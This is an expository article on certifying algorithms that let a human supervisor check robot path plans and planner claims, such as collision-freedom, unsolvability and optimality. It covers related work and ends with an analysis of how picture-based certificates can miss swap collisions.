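# Certifiable algorithms in cyber-physical systems and human approval of safety-critical operations

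## What a supervisor approves and what counts as a certificate

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with evidence of its correctness that someone other than the algorithm's author can check. Programmers have used the idea since the 1990s to catch bugs in software libraries. It is also useful in cyber-physical systems, such as warehouse robot fleets or aircraft guidance tools, in which software senses and moves physical things. One of the two definitions in the glossary entry *cyber physical systems* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes people among the components of such a system, along with the digital and physical parts. Often one of those people has to approve what the software proposes before anything moves.

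Suppose eight robots must cross the same floor in a warehouse for hazardous materials. A program, the planner, proposes a path for each robot. A person, the supervisor, approves or refuses the whole plan and answers for the decision. *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) starts from this kind of setting and explains why the obvious ways of presenting a plan fail. A single drawing of all the paths does not distinguish a safe plan from a collision, because paths can cross safely when two robots use the same spot at different times. A video shows the timing, but the viewer has to watch every pair of robots at every moment, and eight robots make 28 pairs. Almagor and Lahijanian consider this difficult for a person unless the video runs very slowly.

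Sometimes an algorithm has no plan to show the supervisor. Shaull Almagor, a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, gives an example in *Explaining an algorithm’s output*, an interview published by CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results. A robot has to find a key and open a door, and the algorithm reports that no plan for doing this exists. A supervisor who believes the report may send a person in to do the job by hand. If the report came from a bug, that person took the risk for nothing.

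The planner's reputation is not enough evidence either. An algorithm proved correct on paper can be implemented incorrectly, and a false report that no plan exists looks the same as a true one. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) list three guarantees of a planner designed to find the lowest-cost plan: that the plan is correct, that no plan has a lower cost, and that a task reported as unsolvable is unsolvable. Validation programs routinely check the first by replaying the plan. Replaying cannot check the other two, because they are claims that certain plans do not exist.

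The supervisor accepts or refuses a claim, which is an exact statement with its assumptions, such as "on this map, if every robot keeps to its timetable, no two robots are ever in the same cell at the same time". A certificate is evidence that comes with one particular answer and lets an independent party check the claim. The checker examines the certificate and accepts or rejects it, and can be either the supervisor or a program whose result the supervisor relies on.

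### Certificates, approvals and explanations

A certificate here covers a single answer, such as the plan for the next ten minutes on one warehouse floor. Engineers usually associate "certifiable" with regulatory approval, which is an authority's permission to use a product or system. *Assessment of the certifiability for the relevant standards* (Camus, 2019), a document for a European project on the control and verification of cyber-physical systems, uses the word in that regulatory sense. Neither approval nor a certificate implies the other, because an approved planner can still produce a bad plan, and a plan can have a valid certificate even if no authority has reviewed the planner that produced it.

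Certificates are harder to distinguish from explanations, partly because Almagor and Lahijanian call their certificates "explanations". They describe other work on explainable planning in which a user asks why a plan starts with a certain action, and the software lists the properties that a plan without that action would violate. Another approach lists the differences between the proposed plan and one that the user had in mind. These answers help a user understand the planner's choice, but they don't establish that the plan is safe. Software could give a sensible reason for the first action of a plan that ends in a collision.

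The most important property of a certificate is soundness, meaning that if the certificate passes the check, the claim is true. Almagor and Lahijanian add completeness, meaning that every true claim of the given kind has a certificate, and simplicity, meaning that a certificate is easy to find and verify. They remark that all three properties hold together only for very naive problems, because if sound and complete evidence were easy to find, the problem would already be easy.

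Much of the difficulty comes from requiring that a certificate be easy to find. Without that requirement, many hard problems qualify. For example, finding values that make a formula of true-or-false variables true can take enormous effort, while checking a proposed set of values takes one evaluation. A planner with a large computer can do the search, but a supervisor with half a minute cannot. To keep the supervisor's check easy, a designer may have to give up some completeness, but giving up soundness would defeat the purpose of the check.

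### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose the warehouse wants to divide 40 robots into two charging shifts, and certain pairs of robots must not share a shift. A program returns "impossible". Confirming this by brute force would require checking 2³⁹ divisions, more than 500 billion. But suppose the program also lists five conflicts: A with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. If A is in the first shift, B must be in the second, C in the first, D in the second and E in the first, but E conflicts with A. No division can work, however the other 35 robots are assigned. If the program had returned "possible", the list of shifts would have been the certificate, and the checker would only have needed to confirm that no forbidden pair shared a shift.

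In abstract form, this is the problem of colouring a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) with two colours so that joined points differ. It is the first tutorial example in the standard survey of the field, *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010). A theorem guarantees that every graph without a two-colouring contains a ring of odd length, so the algorithm can always show such a ring when no two-colouring exists. *Certifying Algorithms* stresses how little the checker needs to know: a person can check the ring without knowing the theorem, as long as they see that an odd ring rules out a two-colouring.

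Their general scheme has an input *x*, an output *y* and a witness, or certificate, *w*. The checker accepts the triple (*x*, *y*, *w*) only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*. McConnell and colleagues require that the checking program be simple and that the user can easily understand why *w* proves the answer. If the checker rejects the triple, the output may be wrong or only the witness may be, and the user discards the answer in both cases.

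Two-colouring is easy to solve as well as to check, so it undersells the method. McConnell and colleagues therefore turn to the problem of forming as many pairs as possible when only some pairs are allowed, as when robots must team up for heavy lifts. A good algorithm for this is complicated. Its certificate is a whole number written next to each robot, such that every allowed pair either includes a robot labelled 1 or consists of two robots with the same label, 2 or higher. Since each robot can join only one pair, the number of pairs is at most

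*n*₁ + ⌊*n*₂/2⌋ + ⌊*n*₃/2⌋ + …,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of robots labelled *i* and the brackets mean rounding down. In their worked example four points carry the label 1 and three carry the label 2, so there can be at most 4 + 1 = 5 pairs. The program has found five, and nobody can do better. It takes a difficult theorem to show that suitable labels always exist, and a few additions to check them.

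Evidence of this kind usually has to come from the program that produced the result. The survey *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* illustrates this with sorting. Confirming that a sorted list contains exactly the numbers in the original list is essentially as hard as sorting it again. If the sorting program also records where each number came from, a checker can confirm this in time proportional to the length of the list. A supervisor often cannot reconstruct a certificate afterwards, so the planner's designer has to make the planner produce one.

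### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

The idea of a certificate is much older than computers. Given 84 and 60, an extended form of Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor returns 12, together with the equation 12 = 3 · 60 − 2 · 84. Any number that divides both 60 and 84 must divide the right-hand side, which equals 12, so no common divisor is larger than 12. Since 12 divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor.

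The use of certificates in software began with a bug in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. In 1991 its developers added a test for whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. The underlying algorithm was well known and correct. Two years later, a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher a graph that the program had declared impossible to draw, along with a drawing of it. They needed some days to find the bug. According to McConnell and colleagues, the two concluded that a yes or no was not enough for such a complex question and that a program should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check. The running time of the first version that did so grew with the square of the input size, while that of the old test had grown in proportion to the input size. Developing an equally fast certifying version took them longer.

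McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but also of many problems for which nobody has found one. They prove that every deterministic program can be made certifying in a weak sense without a serious loss of speed, but the construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which buyers of robot software usually lack. An advantage of certification is that it works regardless of how the answer was produced, so it catches wrong algorithms as well as wrong implementations. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) extends the method to machine learning, with systems that return verifiable certificates along with their results.

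A second line of work came from operating systems. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, a way for the core of an operating system to run untrusted code safely. The party that will run the code first publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory the code may read or change. The code's author attaches a formal proof that the code complies, and a small validator checks the proof before the code runs. For a set of programs that filter network traffic, this one-time check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the code then needed no further supervision. Producing the proofs was harder. Necula and Lee automated this step for these filters but did not expect full automation in general.

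An alternative to a proof is a digital signature, which shows that a trusted person wrote the code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, calls this weak because trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. A valid proof holds no matter who supplies it. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof, either the validator rejects the package or the altered code still obeys the policy.

In proof-carrying code, the proof covers a program and all its future runs, whereas a certifying algorithm's witness covers only one output. The most useful feature of proof-carrying code for human approval is probably that the party bearing the risk defines "safe" in advance, and the party seeking permission must prove that the program meets that definition.

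### Why a "yes" used to come with nothing

In model checking, a program examines the possible behaviours of a system to decide whether the system meets a specification. If the answer is "no", the model checker normally outputs a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the specification, which an engineer can replay. If the answer is "yes", traditional tools output only that word. Namjoshi observed in *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) that the user must then assume the tool has no bugs. The outputs differ because one bad run is enough to show that a system violates its specification, while showing that it meets the specification takes an argument about all runs.

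Namjoshi showed that a model checker, with some extra bookkeeping, can turn the sets of states it computes into a formal proof of its answer, whether the property holds or fails. A separate program can check that proof without repeating the search.

Tool builders were slow to adopt this as a rule. The hardware model checking competition, where programs analyse digital circuits, first required certificates for both answers in 2024. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports nine entrants, up from three in the previous edition. The winner, ric3, solved 248 of 319 problems, and validating all its certificates added 34% to its running time. Even with that time included, it beat abc, a leading model checker that produces no certificates. Participants told the organisers that getting the model checker right took far more effort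 than producing certificates. In six cases, however, checking pushed the combined time well past the one-hour limit set for model checking alone. Still, the old objection that evidence for a "yes" takes too much effort and computing time has lost most of its force for circuits. That may not hold for a robot moving through continuous space, which, unlike a circuit, has infinitely many states.

Planners traditionally provide no evidence when they report that no plan exists. When they do find a plan, a program can check it by replaying it step by step. But the person who has to approve the plan may not understand it, even if a program can check it quickly.

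### The ALGOCERT project

Almagor made this dependence on the audience part of a research programme. In *Certifiable Algorithms in Automated Verification*, a lecture at the Technion, Almagor (2018) argued that designers who are told that a system meets its specification often need "palpable evidence" of it. The ALGOCERT project followed, funded by a European Union Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship from July 2019 to July 2021. According to CORDIS, it aimed to provide certificates for the correctness of systems and, by analogy, explanations for robot plans that look complicated or counterintuitive to the user.

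*Devising certifiable and explainable algorithms for verification and planning in cyber-physical systems*, the project's report published by CORDIS, begins by observing that no useful notion of certificate fits model checking in general. After a literature review and conversations with people in industry, the project settled on three contexts.

One example is the warehouse problem, where several robots share a floor. A person checks the certificate, which is a short series of pictures in which no two robots' paths touch.

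Another was linear dynamical systems, in which a list of numbers changes over time according to a fixed linear rule. If the system reaches a given target, the time of arrival is sufficient evidence. If it never does, the certificate is a set that contains the system's whole evolution but no part of the target. The project assumed that the checker has unlimited computing power. Almagor and Lahijanian explain the purpose of this assumption using earlier work on program loops. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide in general if such a loop runs forever, but an algorithm can always check a proposed certificate of this kind, given enough time. That is useful to a mathematician but of little help to a supervisor reviewing a plan on a screen.

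The remaining context was control structures with finitely many states, where the project studied symmetry and wanted certificates that an efficient program could check.

From these cases the report concludes that what counts as a certificate depends on what one is explaining and to whom, and that a uniform notion either does not exist or would be less intuitive. Three contexts chosen by one project cannot establish that no uniform notion exists, but they do show that "the planner provides certificates" is incomplete as a specification unless it also says what claim is certified and who or what checks it.

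According to the CORDIS report, the project's results advanced the state of the art "(a little bit)" in their respective domains, and the work was mostly theoretical. Two of the nine publications that CORDIS lists are about robot paths. The report suggests that the robot work could make air traffic control and warehouse operations quicker and safer if industry adopts it properly. Almagor told CORDIS that the methods were not "the holy grail of algorithm certification" but an important stepping stone. The project also implemented its ideas for robot paths, partly by building them into existing planning algorithms, and was still evaluating them at the end of the two years.

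## Stating the claim and the requirements on the planner

The first step in building a certifiable planner is to write down the claim that the supervisor will accept or refuse. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) reports on a US defence research project that develops software together with the evidence for its safety. The report remarks that many software projects fail because of wrong or ill-defined requirements. It includes in the requirements what the software must do, which states the software must avoid and what the software may assume about its environment.

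A claim about a plan needs the same care. It must specify the property, a model of the world (the map, the robots and the moves they can make), a time horizon (the period the claim covers) and the assumptions under which a statement about the model also holds on the real floor.

### From "the plan is safe" to a claim that a program can check

Suppose the planner for the hazardous-materials warehouse returns a timetable for eight robots on a floor divided into square cells, with the message "the plan is safe". Computer scientists call this task multi-agent path finding, which means planning paths for several agents on a shared map so that none collide. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* that papers in the field often leave their assumptions implicit, and they set out the choices needed to define the problem precisely.

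One choice is which events count as collisions. Stern and colleagues distinguish five. In a single step, two robots may occupy the same cell, move between the same two cells in the same direction, or swap cells. A robot may enter a cell that another robot has only just left. Several robots may also rotate, each moving into the cell of the next. Most planners that search directly for paths forbid swaps but let one robot follow close behind another. Some planners that translate the task for a general-purpose solver forbid following too, so "no conflicts" can mean different things for different planners. A strict claim only has to rule out sharing a cell and following directly behind another robot, because the other three events can't happen without one of these.

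Another choice is what a robot does once it has arrived. It can stay in its goal cell and block it, or it can disappear from the map, which makes more sense for cars leaving a junction. *Towards Information-Optimized Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) adopts the first convention as the right one for agents that persist in a shared space. *A General Framework for Dynamic MAPF using Multi-Shot ASP and Tunnels* (2025) generalises the problem definition so that users can specify which convention they mean.

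The standard model also treats a robot as something without volume that occupies exactly one cell and completes every action in exactly one time step. Real robots run late. Stern and colleagues therefore describe *k*-robust plans, which stay free of collisions even if robots fall up to *k* steps behind. With these choices made, "the plan is safe" might become:

> If the eight listed robots follow the attached timetable on the attached map, no two of them are ever in the same cell from step 0 until all eight have arrived, even if some run up to two steps late. A robot that has arrived stays in its goal cell.

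A program can check this in one pass through the timetable by confirming that whenever two robots use the same cell, their planned times are at least three steps apart. If robot A is due in a cell at step 10 and robot B at step 12, they meet there when A runs two steps late, but they would not if B were due at step 13. A gap of three still lets B enter the cell just as a late A leaves it, so if the robots are long enough to touch when that happens, the claim should specify a gap of four.

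The program can't check the assumptions that the map shows every obstacle, each robot fits inside one cell, no robot runs more than two steps late, and nobody else is on the floor.

If forklifts share the floor, the last assumption is false and the property has to change, because no robot can stop a forklift from driving into it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves four versions of safety for a single robot. Static safety means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Passive safety means that the robot is standing still whenever a collision happens, provided that obstacles keep below a known top speed. This allows the robot to stop right in front of a forklift that can no longer brake in time. Passive friendly safety also leaves the forklift enough room to avoid the collision, but the proof then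 has to assume a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for forklifts. Passive orientation safety is for robots that can't see in every direction, and makes them responsible for collisions at their front and sides but not for those from behind. A supervisor who reads "safe" probably expects passive friendly safety, but the proof may only cover passive safety.

Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) report in *I came, I saw, I certified* that industry typically writes safety arguments as free text because fully formal notations are unmanageable in practice, but that free text can be ambiguous and hard to verify. For a claim about one plan, a designer can feasibly write both a formula for the checking program and a sentence for the supervisor, and somebody then has to confirm that the two mean the same thing.

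### Types of claim

The kind of claim largely determines the certificate. *Proof Logging for Optimal Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) matches each of an optimal planner's three outputs to its proof. These pairs fill the first row and the last two rows of the table. The other two rows cover the claims that matter most for moving systems.

| Claim | Certificate | Who can check it | How large it gets |
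|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works | The plan itself | A program that replays it, or a person if the plan is short | One entry per action |
| The robots do not collide | The timetable, or a series of pictures in which no two paths touch | A program for the timetable, a person for the pictures | One entry per robot and time step, or at most one picture per time step |
| The system never reaches a bad state | An invariant: a set of states that contains the start, that the system can never leave and that includes no bad state | Usually a program | Anything from one short formula to a list of all reachable states |
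| No plan exists | An unsolvability certificate | A program | Exponential in the size of the task in the worst case, often much smaller |
| No cheaper plan exists | A lower-bound certificate, plus the plan | A program | Exponential in the worst case, often much smaller |

The last three rows are closely related. "No plan exists" means the system never reaches the goal, so an invariant that excludes the goal can prove it. For "no cheaper plan exists", Dold and colleagues use an invariant over pairs of a state and the cost so far. If no pair in the invariant combines the goal with a cost below 100, no plan costs less than 100.

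Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, explain that a plan is usually short, while a certificate that no plan exists, or that a given plan is optimal, can be exponentially long for most ways of describing planning tasks. This could be avoided only if the complexity classes NP and PSPACE were equal, which few computer scientists expect. However, careful design keeps the certificates short for large classes of tasks.

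### Three properties, then five

Almagor and Lahijanian observed that a certificate scheme can be sound, complete and simple only on easy problems. If every true claim had a certificate that the planner could find within a minute, failing to find one in that time would show that the claim is false. Many planning problems are harder than that. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) describes one of them, the search for paths that fit into a few pictures, as hard even in the size of the map alone.

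This argument does not apply to a planner that has time to search for longer than a minute, but claims that nothing better exists face another obstacle. *CASP* (2026) proves that if every optimal solution to a hard optimisation problem had a certificate that a program could check quickly, then every true statement of the form "all solutions have an objective value of at least *k*" would have a quickly checkable proof too. That proof would be an optimal solution with its certificate. The class coNP would then lie inside the class NP, meaning that a huge family of statements that something does not exist would all have short proofs. Most complexity theorists doubt this. If they are right, no planner can deliver such certificates in every case, however long it runs.

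Almagor and Lahijanian keep soundness but trade completeness against simplicity. If the planner may use any number of pictures, every collision-free plan has a certificate, but a supervisor has to look through every picture. If it may use only four, the check is easy, but some collision-free plans have no certificate. For those plans, the planner has to report "no certificate within four pictures", and the supervisor must not take this to mean that the robots collide.

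In *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) use five properties for certificates that only programs check. Soundness and completeness are the same as before. Efficient generation means producing certificates adds at most a polynomial overhead to the planner's running time. Efficient verification means the checker's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the certificate. Generality means designers can adapt many common planning techniques to produce such certificates.

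Dold and colleagues claim all five properties for their own certificates, although they leave generality as a conjecture. The apparent conflict with Almagor and Lahijanian arises because the two groups measure effort differently. In the list of five, "efficient" is relative to the planner's running time and the certificate's length, both of which can be enormous, while "simple" is relative to a supervisor who wants to decide now. A scheme can therefore have all five properties and still keep the supervisor waiting until the next day.

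Mugdan and colleagues measured the overhead of two certification methods. The simpler one takes a plan of cost *c*, adds a rule that no plan may cost *c* or more, and certifies that the resulting task is unsolvable. For example, in a task where a planner must switch on 20 lights, each with its own switch, a good planner finds the best plan after examining 20 states. The same planner has to examine more than a million states to certify that 19 switches are not enough. The method is sound, complete and as general as the unsolvability certificates it relies on, but it does not generate certificates efficiently.

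Their other method records the planner's reasoning about costs. They tested it on two versions of a standard search algorithm, one with an estimate of the remaining cost and one without. Producing certificates made the planners about ten times slower on average. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, the version without an estimate produced certificates for 88% of the tasks it could solve without them, and the version with an estimate for 82%. With a limit of four hours per certificate, the checker confirmed 98% and 86% of these respectively, and found no errors. Overall, 87% of the solved tasks ended with a confirmed certificate in the version without an estimate, and 70% in the version with one.

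Certification can take much less time than this. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a widely used optimisation program, reports that writing and checking certificates takes no longer than solving the problem.

### Requirements on the planner

For a planner whose output a supervisor has to approve, the two lists of properties lead to the following requirements.

1. With every answer, the planner outputs the exact claim, including the map version, the time horizon and the assumptions.
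2. It outputs the certificate at the same time, in a documented format for which somebody else can write a checker.
3. A certificate that passes the check guarantees the claim.
4. The planner reports "certified", "no certificate found" and "certified that no plan exists" as three different results.
5. Its designers state which true claims it may fail to certify, for example all plans that need more than four pictures.
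6. Planning and certifying together fit into the time available before the robots have to move.
7. The certificate has a maximum size, which the designers choose so that the supervisor or the checking program finishes in time.
8. The format survives a change of planning algorithm.

Few planners will meet all eight requirements, and the eighth is the first one to give up. Without it, engineers have to design a new certificate whenever they replace the algorithm, but a warehouse that runs the same planner for years may never need a new one. A shared format also has benefits beyond one site. In satisfiability solving, where programs decide whether a logical formula can be true, the main tracks of the annual competition have required proofs for several years, according to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025).

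Completeness should be given up next, which means accepting more exceptions under the fifth requirement. The planner then discards good plans because it can't certify them, so robots wait or take detours. If it finds no plan that it can certify, the site needs a manual procedure. Giving up completeness has worse consequences when the claim is that no plan exists. If the planner's report is true but has no certificate, the supervisor doesn't know whether the task is impossible, and a person may have to go in and find out.

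How quickly a planner must produce a certificate depends on the job. A planner for next month's shelf layout can take all night, but a plan for the next ten minutes needs its certificate almost immediately, because once the robots have moved, the certificate covers a situation that no longer exists. Designers can also shift work from the checker to the planner. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a system in which the checker queries two proving programs instead of reading the whole proof. It checked most test cases about a thousand times faster than a conventional checker, but the proving programs and the checker together took longer than conventional checking. This may suit a small device on a robot that has to check plans made by a large server.

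Soundness is required, and ensuring it takes less work than it may seem, because designers prove it once for the format, not for each answer. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in an online archive of computer-checked proofs, proves soundness for the format of Dold and colleagues. Its author produced the soundness proof with the help of two AI models, and a third model then formalised most of the remaining material with little intervention.

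### What practitioners ask

So far the supervisor has mostly wanted to know whether robots collide or whether a plan exists. *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) asked experts what people want to know about the output of multi-robot planners. The researchers interviewed four experts for about an hour each: two from warehouse automation, one from mining, construction and transport, and one from computer games. Ten other experts then filled in a questionnaire, in which they explained the behaviour of planners in animated examples and criticised explanations the researchers had prepared.

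The resulting list has 23 kinds of "why" question. Thirteen concern a particular plan, such as "why is there no plan?", "why did this robot wait here for so long?" and "why is there congestion in this area?". Others concern costs, patterns that recur across plans, the choice of algorithm, and why the site needs so many robots. Four of the ten questionnaire participants added "why does the algorithm take so long to find a path?". Earlier research on explaining multi-robot plans had covered only four kinds: why a plan is feasible, why it is infeasible, why it is not optimal, and why a robot waits so long.

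The sample was small and consisted of people who develop or study planners, not supervisors who approve plans. Brandao and colleagues collected questions but did not measure how often each comes up. The study therefore shows that the range of questions is wide, but not which ones a supervisor most needs answered.

Existing certificates partly answer some of these questions. An unsolvability certificate answers "why is there no plan?" by proving that none exists, but it doesn't necessarily show an engineer what to change. Brandao and colleagues also word this question as "why did the planner fail to obtain a plan?", which is a different question. Their interviewees said that warehouses can have thousands of robots and replan constantly, so they use fast algorithms that don't look for the best plan. Many planners used in practice may also miss a plan that exists, so there may be nothing to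 certify when they fail.

An answer to "Why is this robot waiting?" can make at least two different claims. Aysu Bogatarkan's *Flexible and Explainable Solutions for Multi-Agent Path Finding Problems* (2021) suggests answers such as "if the robot does not wait there, it will collide with another one". A program can check this by replaying the plan without the wait. But the replay keeps all the other robots on their old paths, so it doesn't prove that the wait is necessary, because another robot might have been able to go round. To prove that every plan without the wait is worse by the planner's objective, the planner needs a lower-bound certificate for a modified task, which is far harder to produce. Bogatarkan also allows the answer that the robot didn't need to wait so long, and then offers a better route.

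If the planner doesn't produce optimal plans, the question "Why is this plan optimal?" has no true answer, but a lower-bound certificate can still limit how far the plan could be from optimal. If the plan costs 110 and the certificate proves that no plan costs less than 100, the supervisor knows that the plan is at most 10% above the optimum. No established type of certificate exists for questions about congestion or about why one algorithm outperforms another, so the supervisor has to rely on a good explanation.

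Brandao and colleagues conclude that research has concentrated on feasibility and on optimal methods, while practitioners need explanations for large fleets and imperfect planners. That is a fair criticism of the field's priorities, but it doesn't justify dropping collision certificates. The interviewee from mining and transport argued that where people work next to robots, making robots move as people expect may be more urgent than providing explanations, because people then wouldn't need to ask why a robot moved as it did.

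### How the claim goes wrong

Shankar and colleagues describe Overarching Properties, an approach to assessing safety by checking whether the developers have captured the intent of a system accurately, whether the system is correct with respect to that intent, and whether anything beyond the intent is harmless. A certificate can help with correctness, but the checker will accept it even if the claim misses the intent.

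The collision definition of Almagor and Lahijanian shows how easily this can happen. It compares the positions of two robots only until the shorter of their paths ends. A footnote explains that an agent "disappears" once it has reached its goal. Suppose robot A parks in a cell at step 5 and robot B drives through the same cell at step 9. Under this definition they don't collide. If a new picture starts between those steps, it shows B's path but not A, and the certificate is valid even though B would hit A in a warehouse. Since the definition allows robots to wait in place, the planner can easily fix this by adding waiting steps to every path until the last robot has arrived. But somebody has to notice that the fix is necessary, and the pictures don't show that.

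Translating a task can also change the claim. Mugdan and colleagues warn that nothing verifies the step in their simpler method that turns the original task into an unsolvable one, so a bug there can produce a valid certificate about the wrong task. Wang and Abdulaziz translate planning tasks with durations into a form that an existing model checker can handle. They considered the translation too complex to trust, so they proved it correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

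Assumptions cause a different kind of failure, because often neither of two teams takes responsibility for them. The planner's developers may believe that the two-step limit on delays describes how the robots behave, while the site's engineers believe that the planner copes with delays of any length. If the robots then slow down as their batteries age, delays can exceed the limit while every certificate still passes. Mitsch and colleagues stress that a formal proof can't show whether its model is realistic, and they recommend monitors that check this while the robot is running. The claim should therefore name a person or device responsible for each assumption. The fleet software could be responsible for the delay limit and stop all robots before any of them falls a third step behind. The shift manager could be responsible for the assumption that nobody is on the floor.

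Finally, a supervisor may read a correct claim too broadly. "No plan exists" covers only the actions in the model. If the model contains a locked door and a missing key, the planner can certify that the robot will never get through, even though a caretaker with a spare key could let it in. "No two robots are ever in the same cell" doesn't rule out a robot dropping its load or running out of power halfway. A designer can print the most important exclusions next to the claim, for example "does not cover people on the floor", but only tests with real supervisors can show whether they take them into account.

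## Showing that several robots will not collide

A program can check from a timetable that eight robots never collide, but a supervisor may want to see this for themselves before approving the plan. Almagor and Lahijanian's scheme divides the plan into time segments in which no two robots' paths touch. The planner draws the paths for each segment in a separate picture, and the supervisor rejects the plan if two paths meet in any picture.

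### Cutting a plan into pictures

Almagor and Lahijanian describe the map as a graph whose points are locations and whose lines are permitted moves. A path lists one robot's location at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a robot may wait by staying where it is. They say two robots collide only if they are at the same location at the same time (a vertex collision) or swap locations in a single step, so a robot may enter a location just as another leaves it.

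A still picture can't show timing, so the scheme uses a stricter condition that a still picture can show. It requires the robots' paths to be disjoint, meaning that no location lies on more than one path, even if the robots would be there at different times.

The paper's first example has three robots on a 10-by-10 grid. Their paths cross in a single drawing of the whole 23-step plan, but not in separate drawings of steps 1–9, 10–16 and 17–23.

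Formally, let *T* be the length of the longest path. A decomposition of the plan is a list of times

1 = *t*₀ < *t*₁ < … < *t*ᵣ = *T* + 1

such that, for every *i* from 1 to *r*, the robots' paths from time *t*ᵢ₋₁ to time *t*ᵢ − 1 are disjoint. Each such stretch is a segment, and it runs from one cut to the step before the next. The index of the plan is the smallest *r* for which a decomposition exists, or in other words the smallest number of pictures.

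Every collision-free plan has an index between 1 and *T*, because in the worst case each time step can be its own segment. A plan with index 1 needs only one picture. A 60-step plan with index 60 needs 60 pictures, one for each time step, which is no better than showing the plan as a slow video.

### Finding the fewest pictures

Once a plan exists, finding its index is easy. The algorithm goes through the timetable once and makes every segment as long as it can:

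1. Start a segment at time 1 and mark each robot's location with the robot's name.
2. Go to the next time step. If every robot is in a location that is unmarked or has its own name on it, mark the new locations and repeat this step.
3. If a robot is in a location with another robot's name on it, cut the plan just before this time step. Erase all marks, start a new segment here, mark the robots' current locations and return to step 2.
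4. Stop after time *T*.

Take two robots with this timetable:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | p | x | q | r |
| Robot B | s | t | x | u |

At times 1 and 2, the algorithm marks p and x for A, and s and t for B. At time 3, B enters x, which is already marked for A, so the algorithm cuts the plan before time 3. In the second segment, A visits q and r while B visits x and u, with no location in common. The decomposition is *t*₀ = 1, *t*₁ = 3, *t*₂ = 5. A single segment is impossible because both robots use x, so the index is 2.

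Almagor and Lahijanian prove that no other choice of cuts gives fewer segments. The algorithm makes its first segment as long as possible, so any other division of the plan into disjoint segments must make its first cut at the same time or earlier. Its second segment therefore starts no later than the algorithm's. If that segment also ended later, it would contain the algorithm's entire second segment plus the next time step, in which some robot enters a location that another has already used, so it would not be disjoint. By the same reasoning, each later cut comes no later than the algorithm's corresponding cut, so the other division can't reach the end of the plan with fewer segments.

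The formula in the published proof includes time *t*ᵢ in the segments on both sides of the cut, so programmers should implement the definition instead. In the example above, an algorithm that follows the formula literally gets stuck at time 2, because B enters x just as A leaves it.

The supervisor doesn't have to trust the cutting algorithm, because a bug that misplaces a cut produces either more pictures than necessary or a picture in which two lines meet. The algorithm needs only a finished plan, so a site can add it to its existing planner. Finding a plan with a low index is much harder than cutting a finished one.

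### Swaps between two pictures

In the example, A moves from x to q and B moves from t to x between times 2 and 3. Neither picture shows these moves, because the first ends at time 2 and the second starts at time 3. Every cut leaves out one move of every robot, so a collision during those moves can go unseen.

The following case is not in the paper, but it follows from the definition. Two robots drive towards each other in a corridor that is one cell wide and four cells long:

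| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | a | b | c | d |
| Robot B | d | c | b | a |

Robots A and B crash head-on between times 2 and 3. The algorithm splits the plan into two pictures before time 3. The first shows A moving from a to b at one end of the corridor and B moving from d to c at the other. The second shows A moving from c to d and B from b to a. Neither picture shows the crash, and no lines touch in either, so the supervisor approves the plan.

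When two robots swap locations, each occupies both locations within two consecutive steps, so those steps can never belong to the same segment. The algorithm therefore cuts at every swap, and no picture shows a swap.

The published theory is consistent because, as Kottinger and colleagues state in their 2022 paper, a plan with collisions has no index. But the supervisor uses the pictures to check whether the plan has collisions. On their own, the pictures prove that no two robots are ever in the same location at the same time. They don't rule out swaps, so the supervisor can't use them to detect a bug in a planner's swap rule.

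One remedy is a short program that searches the timetable for swaps. It is easy to write and fast to run, but the supervisor then relies on software for part of the claim, and the same software could just as easily check the rest.

The drawing program can instead start each picture from the positions where the previous one ended, so that every move appears in some picture. In the corridor, A's line from b to c would then lie on top of B's line from c to b. This version is stricter than the original because plans also fail if one robot enters a location as another leaves it. The plan with p, x, q and r would fail for this reason. It would pass if B waited in t for one extra step, with one picture for times 1 to 3 and another for times 3 to 5. If the claim has to rule out close following anyway, as it does when robots may run late, the stricter version doesn't exclude any acceptable plans.

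Designers who want to permit close following can draw the connecting moves as thin arrows and ask the supervisor to look for two arrows that point at each other. But that gives the supervisor a second thing to look for in every picture.

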